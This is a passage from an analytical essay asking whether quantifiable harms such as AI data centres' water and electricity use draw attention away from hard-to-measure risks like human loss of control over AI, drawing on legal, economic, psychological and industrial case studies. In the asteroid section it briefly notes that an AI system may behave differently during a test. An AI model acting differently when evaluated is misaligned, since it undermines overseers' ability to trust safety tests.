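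In their example, someone has killed a woman with a knife. The knife has a palm print resembling her boyfriend's, and one person in 1,000 has a print like that. Suppose a juror thought before hearing about the print that there was a 25% chance that the boyfriend was the killer. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that he would certainly have left a print if he was guilty, and that only coincidence would explain a match if he was innocent. The updated probability is then:

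*0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 0.997*

Tribe noticed two omissions. A guilty boyfriend might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and someone might have framed an innocent one. If the probability is 10% in each case, the result is much lower:

*(0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) ≈ 0.75*

The boyfriend seemed almost certain to be the killer, but there is now a one-in-four chance that he is not. The frequency of the print comes from data, but the two 10% figures do not. Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had missed the possibility of a frame-up because it was hard to fit into their formula. He called this problem "the dwarfing of soft variables" and argued that quantifying only some of the evidence could lead to more mistakes than quantifying none.

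*Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, a later critique, argues that Tribe would bar legal fact-finders from using the kinds of analysis that scientists, engineers and planners use. Tribe's second calculation also shows that mathematics can expose an omission as well as hide one, and he said he objected only to its formal use at trial. He also did not test how jurors respond to figures. Psychologists have often found that people make the opposite error, neglecting statistics about a group when they have a vivid description of one of its members.

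### Legal rules that reward figures

In US federal courts, people who sue must have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending". A family whose well has run dry can meet the injury requirement more easily than someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI.

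A court may recognise a diffuse future harm as an injury if someone can put a number on it. In 2006, a federal appeals court allowed the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to challenge a rule permitting some uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert had put each person's added lifetime risk of skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000. Because the group had nearly half a million members, the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer, and did not need to know which ones. A comparable calculation for loss of control of AI would require a probability that a court would accept.

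Cost-benefit review also favours effects that can be quantified, but it leaves room for others. President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major rules, including those that are difficult to quantify. If analysts can't estimate a benefit, they can work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost. For example, if a rule costs $100 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the rule breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism. Officials still need a reason to believe that the rule would reduce the risk by that much.

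Numerical thresholds make enforcement simpler. The US limit for arsenic in drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre, so a laboratory test can show whether a supplier has exceeded it. Legislators can set thresholds for hard-to-measure risks too, if they can find a proxy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold makes the law easier to apply, but it measures computation rather than the probability of harm.

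### Paying people for measured work

Economists have a formal model of how measurement can redirect effort within an organisation. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this can happen even if the test measures what it covers with perfect accuracy.

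The starkest version of their model has four main assumptions.

- A worker divides time between two tasks, and the personal cost of working depends only on the total time.
- The worker will do a certain amount for a fixed wage and is willing to divide it however the employer prefers.
- The employer can measure performance on only one task, and can pay a bonus for it.
- The unmeasured task is essential, so the work is worth nothing to the employer if the worker neglects it completely.

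Suppose that a regulator employs an inspector to audit water meters and to investigate reports of AI systems acting outside human direction. The regulator can measure the auditing but has no good measure of the investigations. With *m* hours of audits and *u* hours of investigations, the week's work is worth:

*value = $100 × √(m × u)*

For a fixed salary, the inspector willingly works 40 hours a week and splits them equally between audits and investigations, so the work is worth $100 × √(20 × 20) = $2,000. Now the regulator adds a bonus of $5 for each hour of auditing. Moving an hour from investigations to audits earns the inspector $5 and requires no extra effort, so the inspector spends all the time on audits. The inspector also works longer, stopping at 45 hours if the pay needed to induce an extra hour of work rises steadily from zero at 40 hours to $5 at 45. The regulator then pays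 $225 in bonuses for a week's work worth $100 × √(45 × 0) = $0.

A bonus of one cent an hour would have pulled the inspector away from investigations just as completely. Under these assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. Explaining the importance of investigations would not solve the problem, because the inspector has not misunderstood anything or decided that they are unimportant.

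The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly. If the measure is free of error and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is:

*bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂*

- *B₁* and *B₂* are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks.
- *C₁₂* is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other.
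- *C₂₂* is the rate at which further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly.

If *B₁* = 10, *B₂* = 8, *C₂₂* = 2 and the tasks compete (*C₁₂* = 1), the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. The best bonus is 10 if the tasks do not affect each other (*C₁₂* = 0) and 14 if work on one makes the other easier (*C₁₂* = −1). For example, an inspector who learns how a data centre operates while auditing its meters may be better at investigating the AI systems inside it, and rewarding audits would then lead to more investigations.

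The problem also disappears if the employer can give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. In the example, one inspector could audit meters for a bonus while a colleague investigated AI systems for a fixed salary. A water utility and a government AI safety institute already have separate staff, so a bonus at the utility would take no time from the institute. The two could compete only through something they share, such as a legislature's budget.

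Monitoring the unmeasured task by other means can also help. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion, but home remodelling contracts rarely do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and check quality. A worker with a personal stake in the unmeasured task is also less likely to neglect it. Fast-food franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of extra sales revenue, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

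These patterns fit the model but do not show how often bonuses damage unmeasured work. The article's clearest case is a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography pupils answers to the statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. The same concern about what managers reward applies to injury rates in the oil industry and benchmarks for AI safety.

### The McNamara fallacy

In the multitask model, people can neglect unmeasured work while knowing that it matters. The *McNamara fallacy* is the further mistake of concluding that whatever is hard to measure does not matter. The social researcher Daniel Yankelovich coined the term in a 1971 speech to marketing executives, naming it after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War. He described four steps:

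1. Measure whatever is easy to measure.
2. Disregard everything else, or give it an arbitrary number.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important.
4. Conclude that it does not exist.

Yankelovich had no objection to the first step. He called the second misleading, the third blindness and the fourth suicide. According to one account, McNamara was listing measures of progress in the Vietnam War when Edward Lansdale, an air force general, told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara wrote it down in pencil and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased it.

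An official could take the second step with loss of control by leaving it out of an assessment because nobody has measured it, or by giving it an arbitrary probability to make the assessment look complete. But regulators who publish figures for water have taken only the first step. To show that they have committed the fallacy, a critic would need evidence that they treat the lack of a figure for loss of control as a reason to think the risk is small.

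### Dread and novelty

Research on how people perceive risk suggests that loss of control has some advantages of its own in gaining attention. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of experts ranked it 20th.

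The lay groups ranked nuclear power first even though they expected few deaths from it in an average year. Slovic found that people's judgements also reflected two other sets of qualities. A hazard scores highly on *dread* if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and highly on the *unknown* dimension if it is new, hard to observe and delayed in its effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. The experts' rankings followed estimates of annual deaths much more closely.

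Loss of control over AI has nearly all these qualities, while a data centre's water use has few. If dread alone determined attention, the public would pay more attention to loss of control, and the lack of a measure would do little to change that. Experts would be more likely to put the measured harm first.

People made these judgements about hazards that researchers had presented to them. People can worry about a hazard without giving it much attention, as with climate change during the pandemic. Dread also requires a feeling. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes judgements as guided by *affect*, a rapid sense that something is good or bad. An abstract phrase such as "loss of control" may not produce that sense as readily as a film about a killer robot.

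### Availability cascades

People also tend to judge a danger as more likely if they can easily think of an example. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how this tendency can spread alarm through a society. In an *availability cascade*, some people express alarm, others hear it and find the danger more plausible, and their own remarks make it more familiar still. Some join in because they take other people's alarm as evidence, while others keep quiet about their doubts to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. Activists, journalists and companies can start or speed up a cascade by publicising a suitable example.

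One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. In 1978, residents' fears about their children's health became national news. The government eventually relocated hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up toxic sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of serious harm to health was weak and that the alarm had grown because alarm itself caused more alarm.

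If they were right, an issue can reach the top of the agenda without a reliable measure of harm. But their account does not predict that unmeasured risks will generally get more attention than measured ones. A cascade needs something that people can remember and repeat, such as a sick child or a striking statistic. There has been no loss-of-control catastrophe to serve as the example, but a frightening incident with an AI system could.

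### One victim or many

The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to a larger number of people described by statistics. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes an experiment in which people who had just earned $5 for completing a survey could donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have weakened the story's effect.

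In another of the experiments, participants first learned that people tend to give more to identifiable victims. This removed the difference because they gave less to the individual and no more in response to the statistics, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society.

Even a small step towards identifying a recipient may increase giving. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes a 2003 experiment in which people gave more if the recipient had already been chosen than if the recipient had not yet been chosen. This suggests that efforts to prevent future harm may attract less support, because nobody can yet say who the victims would be.

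Feelings also respond poorly to scale. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) reports that people who valued something by calculation gave more weight to larger quantities, while people who relied on feeling noticed the difference between none and some but largely ignored further increases. An emotional appeal about human extinction may therefore gain little from mentioning that billions of people would die.

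Later research has weakened the case for the identifiable victim effect. In 2016, a meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found only a small average effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two of the experiments by Small and colleagues with about 1,000 participants and found no effect. The donations in the replication were hypothetical, which may explain part of the difference. The original result is now too uncertain to support a general rule that stories move people more than statistics do. The newer findings are still consistent with insensitivity to scale, since people gave about as much to one victim as to many.

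### Which agendas reward numbers and which reward stories

Love Canal shows that an issue can depend on stories at one stage and numbers at another. Families' accounts helped to produce the Superfund law, but the Environmental Protection Agency then had to decide which of thousands of polluted sites deserved priority. It built a scoring system based on factors such as the toxicity of the waste and the number of people nearby. A site generally needs a score of at least 28.5 to qualify for the national priority list. A site with a score of 20 would generally not qualify, even if its residents' stories were moving enough to attract reporters.

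Stories have the clearest advantage over numbers on the media agenda. In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, drama and novelty strongly influence which issues are selected, and a number that readers cannot evaluate adds little of either. On the public agenda, a figure with a clear reference point can help, but dread of a risk can affect attention more than the number of deaths it causes. Numbers matter most on the policy agenda once officials must rank cases, write enforceable rules or defend a decision in court. Before then, legislators respond to many of the same stories as their voters.

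Premise 2 is therefore strongest for regulators and for organisations that reward staff by results. Even there, the advantage of being measured is hard to separate from the advantage of having already happened. When a well runs dry, a utility can measure the loss, a court can recognise an injury and a journalist can interview the family. Fraud with AI-generated content is a better test because it has many victims but little systematic data. If it gets as much coverage as water but fewer enforceable rules, the lack of data is a likely reason. If it gets as much coverage and as many rules, the existence of victims probably matters more than measurement.

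## Past cases of measured harms and larger unmeasured risks

Experiments and economic models suggest how a measured harm could draw effort away from an unmeasured risk. Past cases from other fields can help test this because their outcomes are known. At a refinery, on a drilling rig and in large banks, people were reassured by good figures while missing a much bigger danger. Measurements of the ozone layer and asteroids, however, helped remote dangers gain attention and money. Most of these cases are famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show which pattern is more common.

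### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a lunch to celebrate their excellent injury record. Shortly after they returned to their trailers, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited.

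The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, distinguished two kinds of safety. *Personal safety* concerns accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. *Process safety* concerns leaks, corrosion and equipment failures, which can lead to explosions. The panel found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety at its five US refineries, and had mistaken fewer injuries for a sign that it was managing the risk of explosions.

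The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, examined the cause of the Texas City accident, which was outside the panel's remit. Its 2007 report found that the refinery's injury rate had been a third of the industry average, even though three workers had died there in 2004. Meanwhile, leaks from pipes or vessels had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

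The evidence that the injury rate affected decisions is unusually direct. A BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees shortly before the explosion reported that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. Injuries counted against the managers in charge at the time, but neglected equipment might not cause harm until someone else was in charge.

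But BP did measure process safety at Texas City. It counted leaks and recorded the share of follow-up actions from process safety reviews that staff completed on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager said it had fallen since BP removed the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. The multitask model would predict this decline, but BP could measure both kinds of safety, and the difference was in which it rewarded.

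Not all of the lost effort went into preventing injuries. BP's refining executives called for a 25% budget cut for 2005, although the refinery's manager recovered part of the money. Employees told the consultants that the refinery rewarded production and meeting the budget above everything else. A plan written eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The reassuring injury rate made this warning easier to discount, but cost-cutting gave managers a separate reason to discount it.

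Injury figures may also have influenced the regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). After an explosion at a Phillips chemical plant killed 23 people in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing, and proposed to give more weight to the risk of catastrophe when choosing what to inspect. It issued a process safety rule in 1992. But OSHA also began collecting injury data from individual workplaces during the 1990s, and the Chemical Safety Board thought this had probably shifted inspections towards those with high injury rates. From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors did none of the comprehensive planned inspections that OSHA had designed to enforce the rule at refineries.

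A shortage of experts is another explanation. An OSHA official said the agency had only one fully trained and experienced process safety team, with three or four inspectors. Britain also records workplace injuries, but it inspected each of its nine refineries every year and spent 80 to 150 days on each, so a regulator could count injuries without neglecting explosions.

The parallel with AI is weakest on the most important mistake at Texas City, where BP's managers used injury rates to judge the risk of an explosion. Nobody treats a data centre's low water use as evidence that people can control the AI systems inside it. A closer parallel would be a developer that took a low rate of offensive answers as proof that its model was safe in every respect. The cases also differ because refineries had exploded before, so engineers knew which warning signs to look for.

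### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP was again celebrating a good injury record on the day of a disaster. On 20 April 2010, executives were visiting the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico that BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. They were there partly to congratulate the crew on its low injury rate. That evening the Macondo well blew out, killing 11 people.

By then BP had read two reports explaining that injury rates do not measure the risk of a major accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) shows that the companies' figures had changed little. BP's 2009 safety summary for the Gulf gave numbers for injuries and oil spills. It had entries for overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks, but gave no numbers for them. It had no entry for *well kicks*, unplanned flows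 of fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout.

Transocean required everyone on the rig to fill in a card each day about safe or unsafe behaviour. Workers could easily spot a colleague without safety glasses, but a weakness in the well was much harder to see. In September 2009 the company's president, Steven Newman, told senior managers that its safety indicators had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". Transocean was still using such figures to calculate executives' bonuses when the well blew out.

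One of those figures was the total recordable incident rate, which has a standard formula:

*rate = recordable injuries and deaths × 200,000 ÷ hours worked*

The formula gives a death the same weight as a cut that needs stitches. For example, if a company's staff work 40 million hours in a year, either 11 deaths or 11 such cuts would add 0.055 to the rate. Transocean's rate for 2010, the year of the disaster, was 0.74, and its bonus formula produced a payout of 115% for safety. The board's pay committee reduced this to 67.4% because of the deaths, but the company still called 2010 its best year for safety. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

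The Chemical Safety Board lists several other companies that had good injury records before or around the time of a serious accident. One refinery in Washington State won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion killed seven workers. Because the Board investigates accidents, its list leaves out sites with low injury rates and no explosion. The list is good evidence that a low injury rate gives little assurance that a site will not have an explosion, but it cannot show that working to reduce injuries makes explosions more likely.

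The oil industry did develop better measures. After Texas City, the Board recommended a standard for measuring process safety, and the American Petroleum Institute published one for refineries and petrochemical plants in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout. It has four tiers:

1. Leaks with the most serious consequences, such as a death or a large fire.
2. Leaks with less serious consequences.
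3. Occasions when a process exceeds its limits and a safety system has to act.
4. The condition of the safeguards themselves, such as whether staff carry out inspections on time.

Major explosions are too rare at any one refinery to give a useful rate, but events in the lower tiers are common enough to count, so refineries can track a catastrophic risk through its precursors. AI developers could try something similar by logging the minor, containable deviations that Stix and colleagues describe. But engineers have investigated enough explosions to know which small failures tend to precede them, while nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control of AI. A fall in minor incidents could mean that the systems were safer, or that the developer was counting the wrong incidents.

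### Value at risk before the financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks estimated their trading risk with *value at risk*, the loss that, based on past prices, they should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's daily value at risk is £10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on two or three of about 250 trading days a year. The figure does not indicate whether the loss on those days would be £11 million or £1 billion.

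Regulators also used value at risk to decide how much capital banks needed to absorb trading losses. *The Turner Review* (2009), by Adair Turner, then chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, identified four problems with the method:

- **Short memories.** Banks often used only about a year of past prices, so a calm year made the future look calm.
- **Extreme losses.** Many models assumed that price changes followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), which made very large losses seem almost impossible.
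- **Other banks.** Each bank's model treated its own trades as too small to move the market and independent of what others did. In the crisis, many banks tried to sell at once.
- **Uncertainty.** Past prices may not reveal the probabilities of future ones at all. Turner cited Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

The resulting capital requirements could be tiny. At one bank in the Review, trading assets made up 57% of all assets in 2007. The capital required against market risk was only 0.1% of the trading assets' value, so a 0.1% fall in that value would have used it up.

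Using value at risk could also increase the danger it was supposed to limit. When prices were stable, measured risk fell and banks took larger positions, which left the financial system more exposed if prices dropped. Measured risk was low in the spring of 2007, a few months before the crisis began.

Turner argued that the mathematics gave bankers and regulators "false assurance" that they could ignore simpler warnings, such as the rapid growth of credit. That growth was measured too, with British mortgage debt rising from 50% to more than 80% of national income in the decade before the crisis. But value at risk, not debt ratios, determined how much capital a bank needed for its trading. As at Texas City, people recorded the warning figures but based their decisions on a different one.

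RiskMetrics Group (2009), which sold risk-measurement tools and so had a stake in the argument, disputed some of the objections to value at risk. The method does not require a bell curve, for instance, because a bank can read its worst 1% of days directly from past results. The company added objections of its own but still saw a place for short-term risk measures in capital rules.

The effect of value at risk is also hard to isolate, because bankers might have found another reason for confidence without it. The market prices of insurance against bank defaults implied that risk was historically low, and rising share prices encouraged bankers to keep expanding. Turner also blamed high borrowing and the growth of lightly regulated lending outside banks.

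Value at risk was meant to measure the danger that it missed, whereas statistics on AI's water use are not meant to measure AI's larger risks. Safety tests for AI models are a better match, because if good results persuade a developer to give a model more freedom, the developer will be more exposed to any danger the tests miss. The comparison fails on recovery, because governments were able to rescue the banks in October 2008, at great cost, while the most severe form of loss of control is irreversible by definition.

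### Climate change and biodiversity

People who relied on injury rates and value at risk misjudged a danger within their own organisation. Climate change and biodiversity loss are separate public issues, as are AI's water use and loss of control over AI, so they are a closer comparison. Treaties on both opened for signature in 1992. Climate change has familiar global measures, such as average temperature and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Biodiversity includes the variety of genes, species and ecosystems, and no single number summarises it. If measurement attracts attention, climate change should get more attention than biodiversity loss.

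*Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues, 2018) compared press coverage of climate change and biodiversity in the United States, Canada and Britain from 1991 to 2016. Climate change received up to eight times as much coverage, and differences in the amount of scientific research did not explain the gap.

Measurement is only one possible explanation for why climate change gets more coverage than biodiversity. Legagneux and colleagues found that coverage of climate change often rose around particular events, but found no such link for biodiversity. Climate change is also tied to fuel prices and energy policy, which would attract reporters even without reliable measurements of global temperature.

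Veríssimo, MacMillan and colleagues examined displacement more directly in *Has Climate Change Taken Prominence over Biodiversity Conservation?* (2014). They tracked scientific papers, newspaper articles, and funding from the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation since the late 1980s. They concluded that climate change had become the more prominent issue and urged conservationists to look for shared benefits instead of treating this as a defeat.

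These trends are strong evidence that biodiversity received less attention than climate change, but weak evidence that climate change crowded it out, because they cannot show how much coverage or money biodiversity would have received if climate change had remained obscure.

Some crowding in is also likely, because climate change is itself a cause of biodiversity loss. A 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental scientific body, ranked it third among the direct causes, behind changes in land and sea use and the direct exploitation of wildlife. Protecting a forest to store carbon can also save the species that live there, although replacing natural habitat with fuel crops can harm wildlife.

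The connection between water use and loss of control is weaker. A data centre's water use does not make its AI systems harder to control, though a limit on new data centres could slow the development of more capable systems. The climate case also shows that the better-measured issue need not be the smaller or more immediate one. Much of the concern about climate change comes from projections of harm decades ahead.

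### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. People could not see or feel ozone loss, and the cancers it caused would appear only years later.

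British scientists had measured the ozone above the Halley research station in Antarctica since the 1950s. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that October ozone levels there had fallen by about a third. An American satellite had recorded the same decline, but NASA's software had flagged the lowest readings as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them.

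In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the production of CFCs. They had begun addressing the danger before the Antarctic measurements were published. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments had signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer two months before the *Nature* paper appeared. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later played down the influence of the Antarctic findings on the Protocol, because scientists had not yet established the cause of the ozone loss.

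Theory had put the issue on the agenda, but after 1987 there is better evidence that measurements helped to strengthen what had been a modest response. Research flights over Antarctica linked the ozone loss there to chlorine from CFCs, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to replace the Protocol's partial cuts with a complete phase-out.

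Ozone was a useful proxy for harm because scientists knew that less ozone lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes cancer. Governments could therefore act without waiting to count extra cases. AI has no equivalent quantity, since no established theory relates training computation to the probability of losing control. CFCs also had few producers, who could develop substitutes, whereas AI companies are competing to build the capabilities that cause concern.

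### Asteroid surveys

No large asteroid has struck the Earth in recorded history, but scientists can estimate how often such impacts happen, using craters from past impacts and telescope counts of asteroids that cross the Earth's path. In *Impacts on the Earth by Asteroids and Comets* (1994), Chapman and Morrison put the chance of a collision with an object about 2 kilometres across at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. They thought such a collision could kill a large part of the world's population.

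The US House of Representatives asked NASA to study the danger from asteroids in 1990. Congressional interest grew in 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre across within ten years, and in 2011 it announced that it had passed 90%.

Attention therefore came before the full count, but the count then let Congress set targets and see how far NASA was from meeting them. A 2005 law required the agency to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. Astronomers had found fewer than half by the deadline, but NASA's inspector general reported that the annual budget for this work rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit, in a test of how to deflect a dangerous one.

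The survey also reduced the estimated risk. Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century, so the remaining danger comes mostly from objects they have not yet found.

This is the most encouraging precedent for a catastrophe without a modern example, but asteroids are much easier to study than AI. Their orbits follow well-understood laws and are not affected by observation, whereas an AI system may behave differently during a test. Developers also replace their models every few months. Researchers can use craters to estimate how often asteroids hit Earth, but they have no similar record for estimating how often people will lose control of AI.

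### What separates the cases

The cases differ in whether people used the measured quantity to judge the larger danger, and in how well it suited that purpose.

| Measured quantity | Larger danger | Did people use one to judge the other? | Was it a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rates | Explosions and blowouts | Yes | No |
| Value at risk | Collapse of the banking system | Yes | No |
| Global temperature and carbon dioxide | Biodiversity loss | No | Only in part |
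| Ozone above Antarctica | Skin cancer and other harm from radiation | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids found | A catastrophic impact | Yes | Yes |
| Data centres' water use | Loss of control of AI | No | No |

A poor proxy does the most damage when people trust it. BP's executives saw a low injury rate and concluded that intervention was less urgent, so lack of time was not the only reason they gave explosions too little attention. A good proxy can help prevent harm by letting people track a danger early.

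A measure's influence also depended on whether it was tied to rewards or decision rules. BP's leak counts and Britain's debt ratios were both available, but bonuses did not depend on the leak counts and capital requirements did not depend on the debt ratios. The asteroid count became influential partly because Congress set a legal target for it. Publishing a measure of loss of control may therefore achieve little unless someone has to act on the result.

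Another condition is that the same people are responsible for both problems. A refinery manager had to divide one budget between preventing falls and replacing corroded pipes. Legislators and campaigners may face a similar choice between water and AI safety, but a water utility does not.

These conditions make Texas City a poor model for the claim about water use and loss of control, even though it is the best-documented case of a measured harm obscuring a larger risk. Climate change and biodiversity are a closer match, because they are separate issues that compete for coverage and funding. Researchers have found a large gap in attention between them, but have not established that one issue caused the other's neglect.

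## AI's energy and water use

Data centres' use of electricity and water is among the easiest to quantify of the harms that people attribute to AI. It has also provoked a fast-growing public backlash, which makes it a good test of premise 2. But published estimates for answering one chatbot question range from 0.24 to nearly 7 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, and from 0.26 to 50 millilitres (mL) of water. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted.

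### What one prompt uses

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) measured how much electricity text prompts to Gemini, the company's AI assistant, use. In May 2025 the median prompt used 0.24 Wh of electricity, less than watching television for nine seconds, and 0.26 mL of water, about five drops. To calculate electricity use, the researchers logged how much power Gemini's machines drew, added the buildings' overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts.

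The activities that an estimate counts make up its *system boundary*. Google's had four parts.

| Component | Energy for the median prompt (Wh) |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |

Many earlier studies measured little more than the energy used by AI chips running under ideal conditions. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they did the same, using only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Even their broader measurement excludes the energy used by model training, networks outside Google's data centres and the user's phone or laptop.

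Researchers outside the companies cannot measure energy use directly, so they have to estimate it. In 2023 Alex de Vries used chip specifications and assumptions about the length of questions and answers to estimate that a prompt to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, used about 3 Wh. Ritchie wrote in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that by 2025 estimates for a typical text prompt seemed to have converged on about 0.3 Wh, but still thought that companies should disclose more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar figure of 0.34 Wh but did not explain what it covered.

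The older, higher estimates may have been accurate when they were made. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. That implies the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above de Vries's figure for ChatGPT. Per-prompt figures go out of date so quickly that a measurement from 2025 is a poor guide to 2026.

### Water on site and at the power station

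Google did not meter the water behind each prompt. Its researchers took the energy that the computers used, leaving out overhead, and multiplied it by the average water consumption of Google's data centres. That average was 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 1.15 mL per Wh:

*(0.24 − 0.02) × 1.15 ≈ 0.25 mL*

The published figure of 0.26 mL differs slightly because of rounding.

A data centre's water *withdrawal* is everything it takes in, including what it later returns, while its *consumption* is the part that evaporates and can't be reused nearby. Google consumes about 80% of what it withdraws, so the median prompt accounts for about 0.33 mL of withdrawal. The gap is far wider at some power stations, which pass river water through their cooling systems once and return nearly all of it. Comparing one industry's withdrawals with another's consumption can therefore be very misleading.

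The water used at power stations is also the largest omission from Google's figure. Shehabi and colleagues (2024), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that generating electricity for American data centres used 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, or about 4.5 litres for every kWh they consumed. At that rate, the median prompt would need another 1.1 mL, for a total of roughly 1.35 mL. The rate is only a rough national average, since coal plants use a great deal of water and wind farms use almost none.

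The best-known figure for AI's water use depends on which water is counted. In 2023, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used a 500 mL bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 mL each. Elsworth and colleagues present Google's figure as orders of magnitude lower than the top of this range. But the GPT-3 estimate included water used to generate electricity, which Google's figure leaves out. If both included it, the GPT-3 estimate would be 7 to 37 times Google's figure, instead of 38 to 192 times. Newer chips and more efficient software could explain much of the remaining difference.

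The water-bottle estimate is for a model that is now obsolete, but the idea behind it has spread widely. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* describes friends who asked whether ChatGPT wasted water, though they knew almost nothing else about AI.

An average figure for water per prompt also doesn't show where the water comes from. Google has said that its new data centres in places with severe water stress will normally use air cooling, which needs almost no water on site. Air cooling tends to use more electricity, so water use at a power station in another river basin may offset some of the saving. This could still benefit a town where water is scarce.

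### From one prompt to a year

Suppose that a billion people each send ten text prompts a day, or 3.65 trillion a year, and that every prompt uses as much as Google's median:

*electricity = 3.65 trillion × 0.24 Wh ≈ 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh)*

*on-site water = 3.65 trillion × 0.26 mL ≈ 0.95 billion litres*

The world's data centres used 485 TWh (485 billion kWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The imagined prompts would account for about 0.2% of that. Cooling for them would consume less than half as much water as Google's data centres in The Dalles did in 2025.

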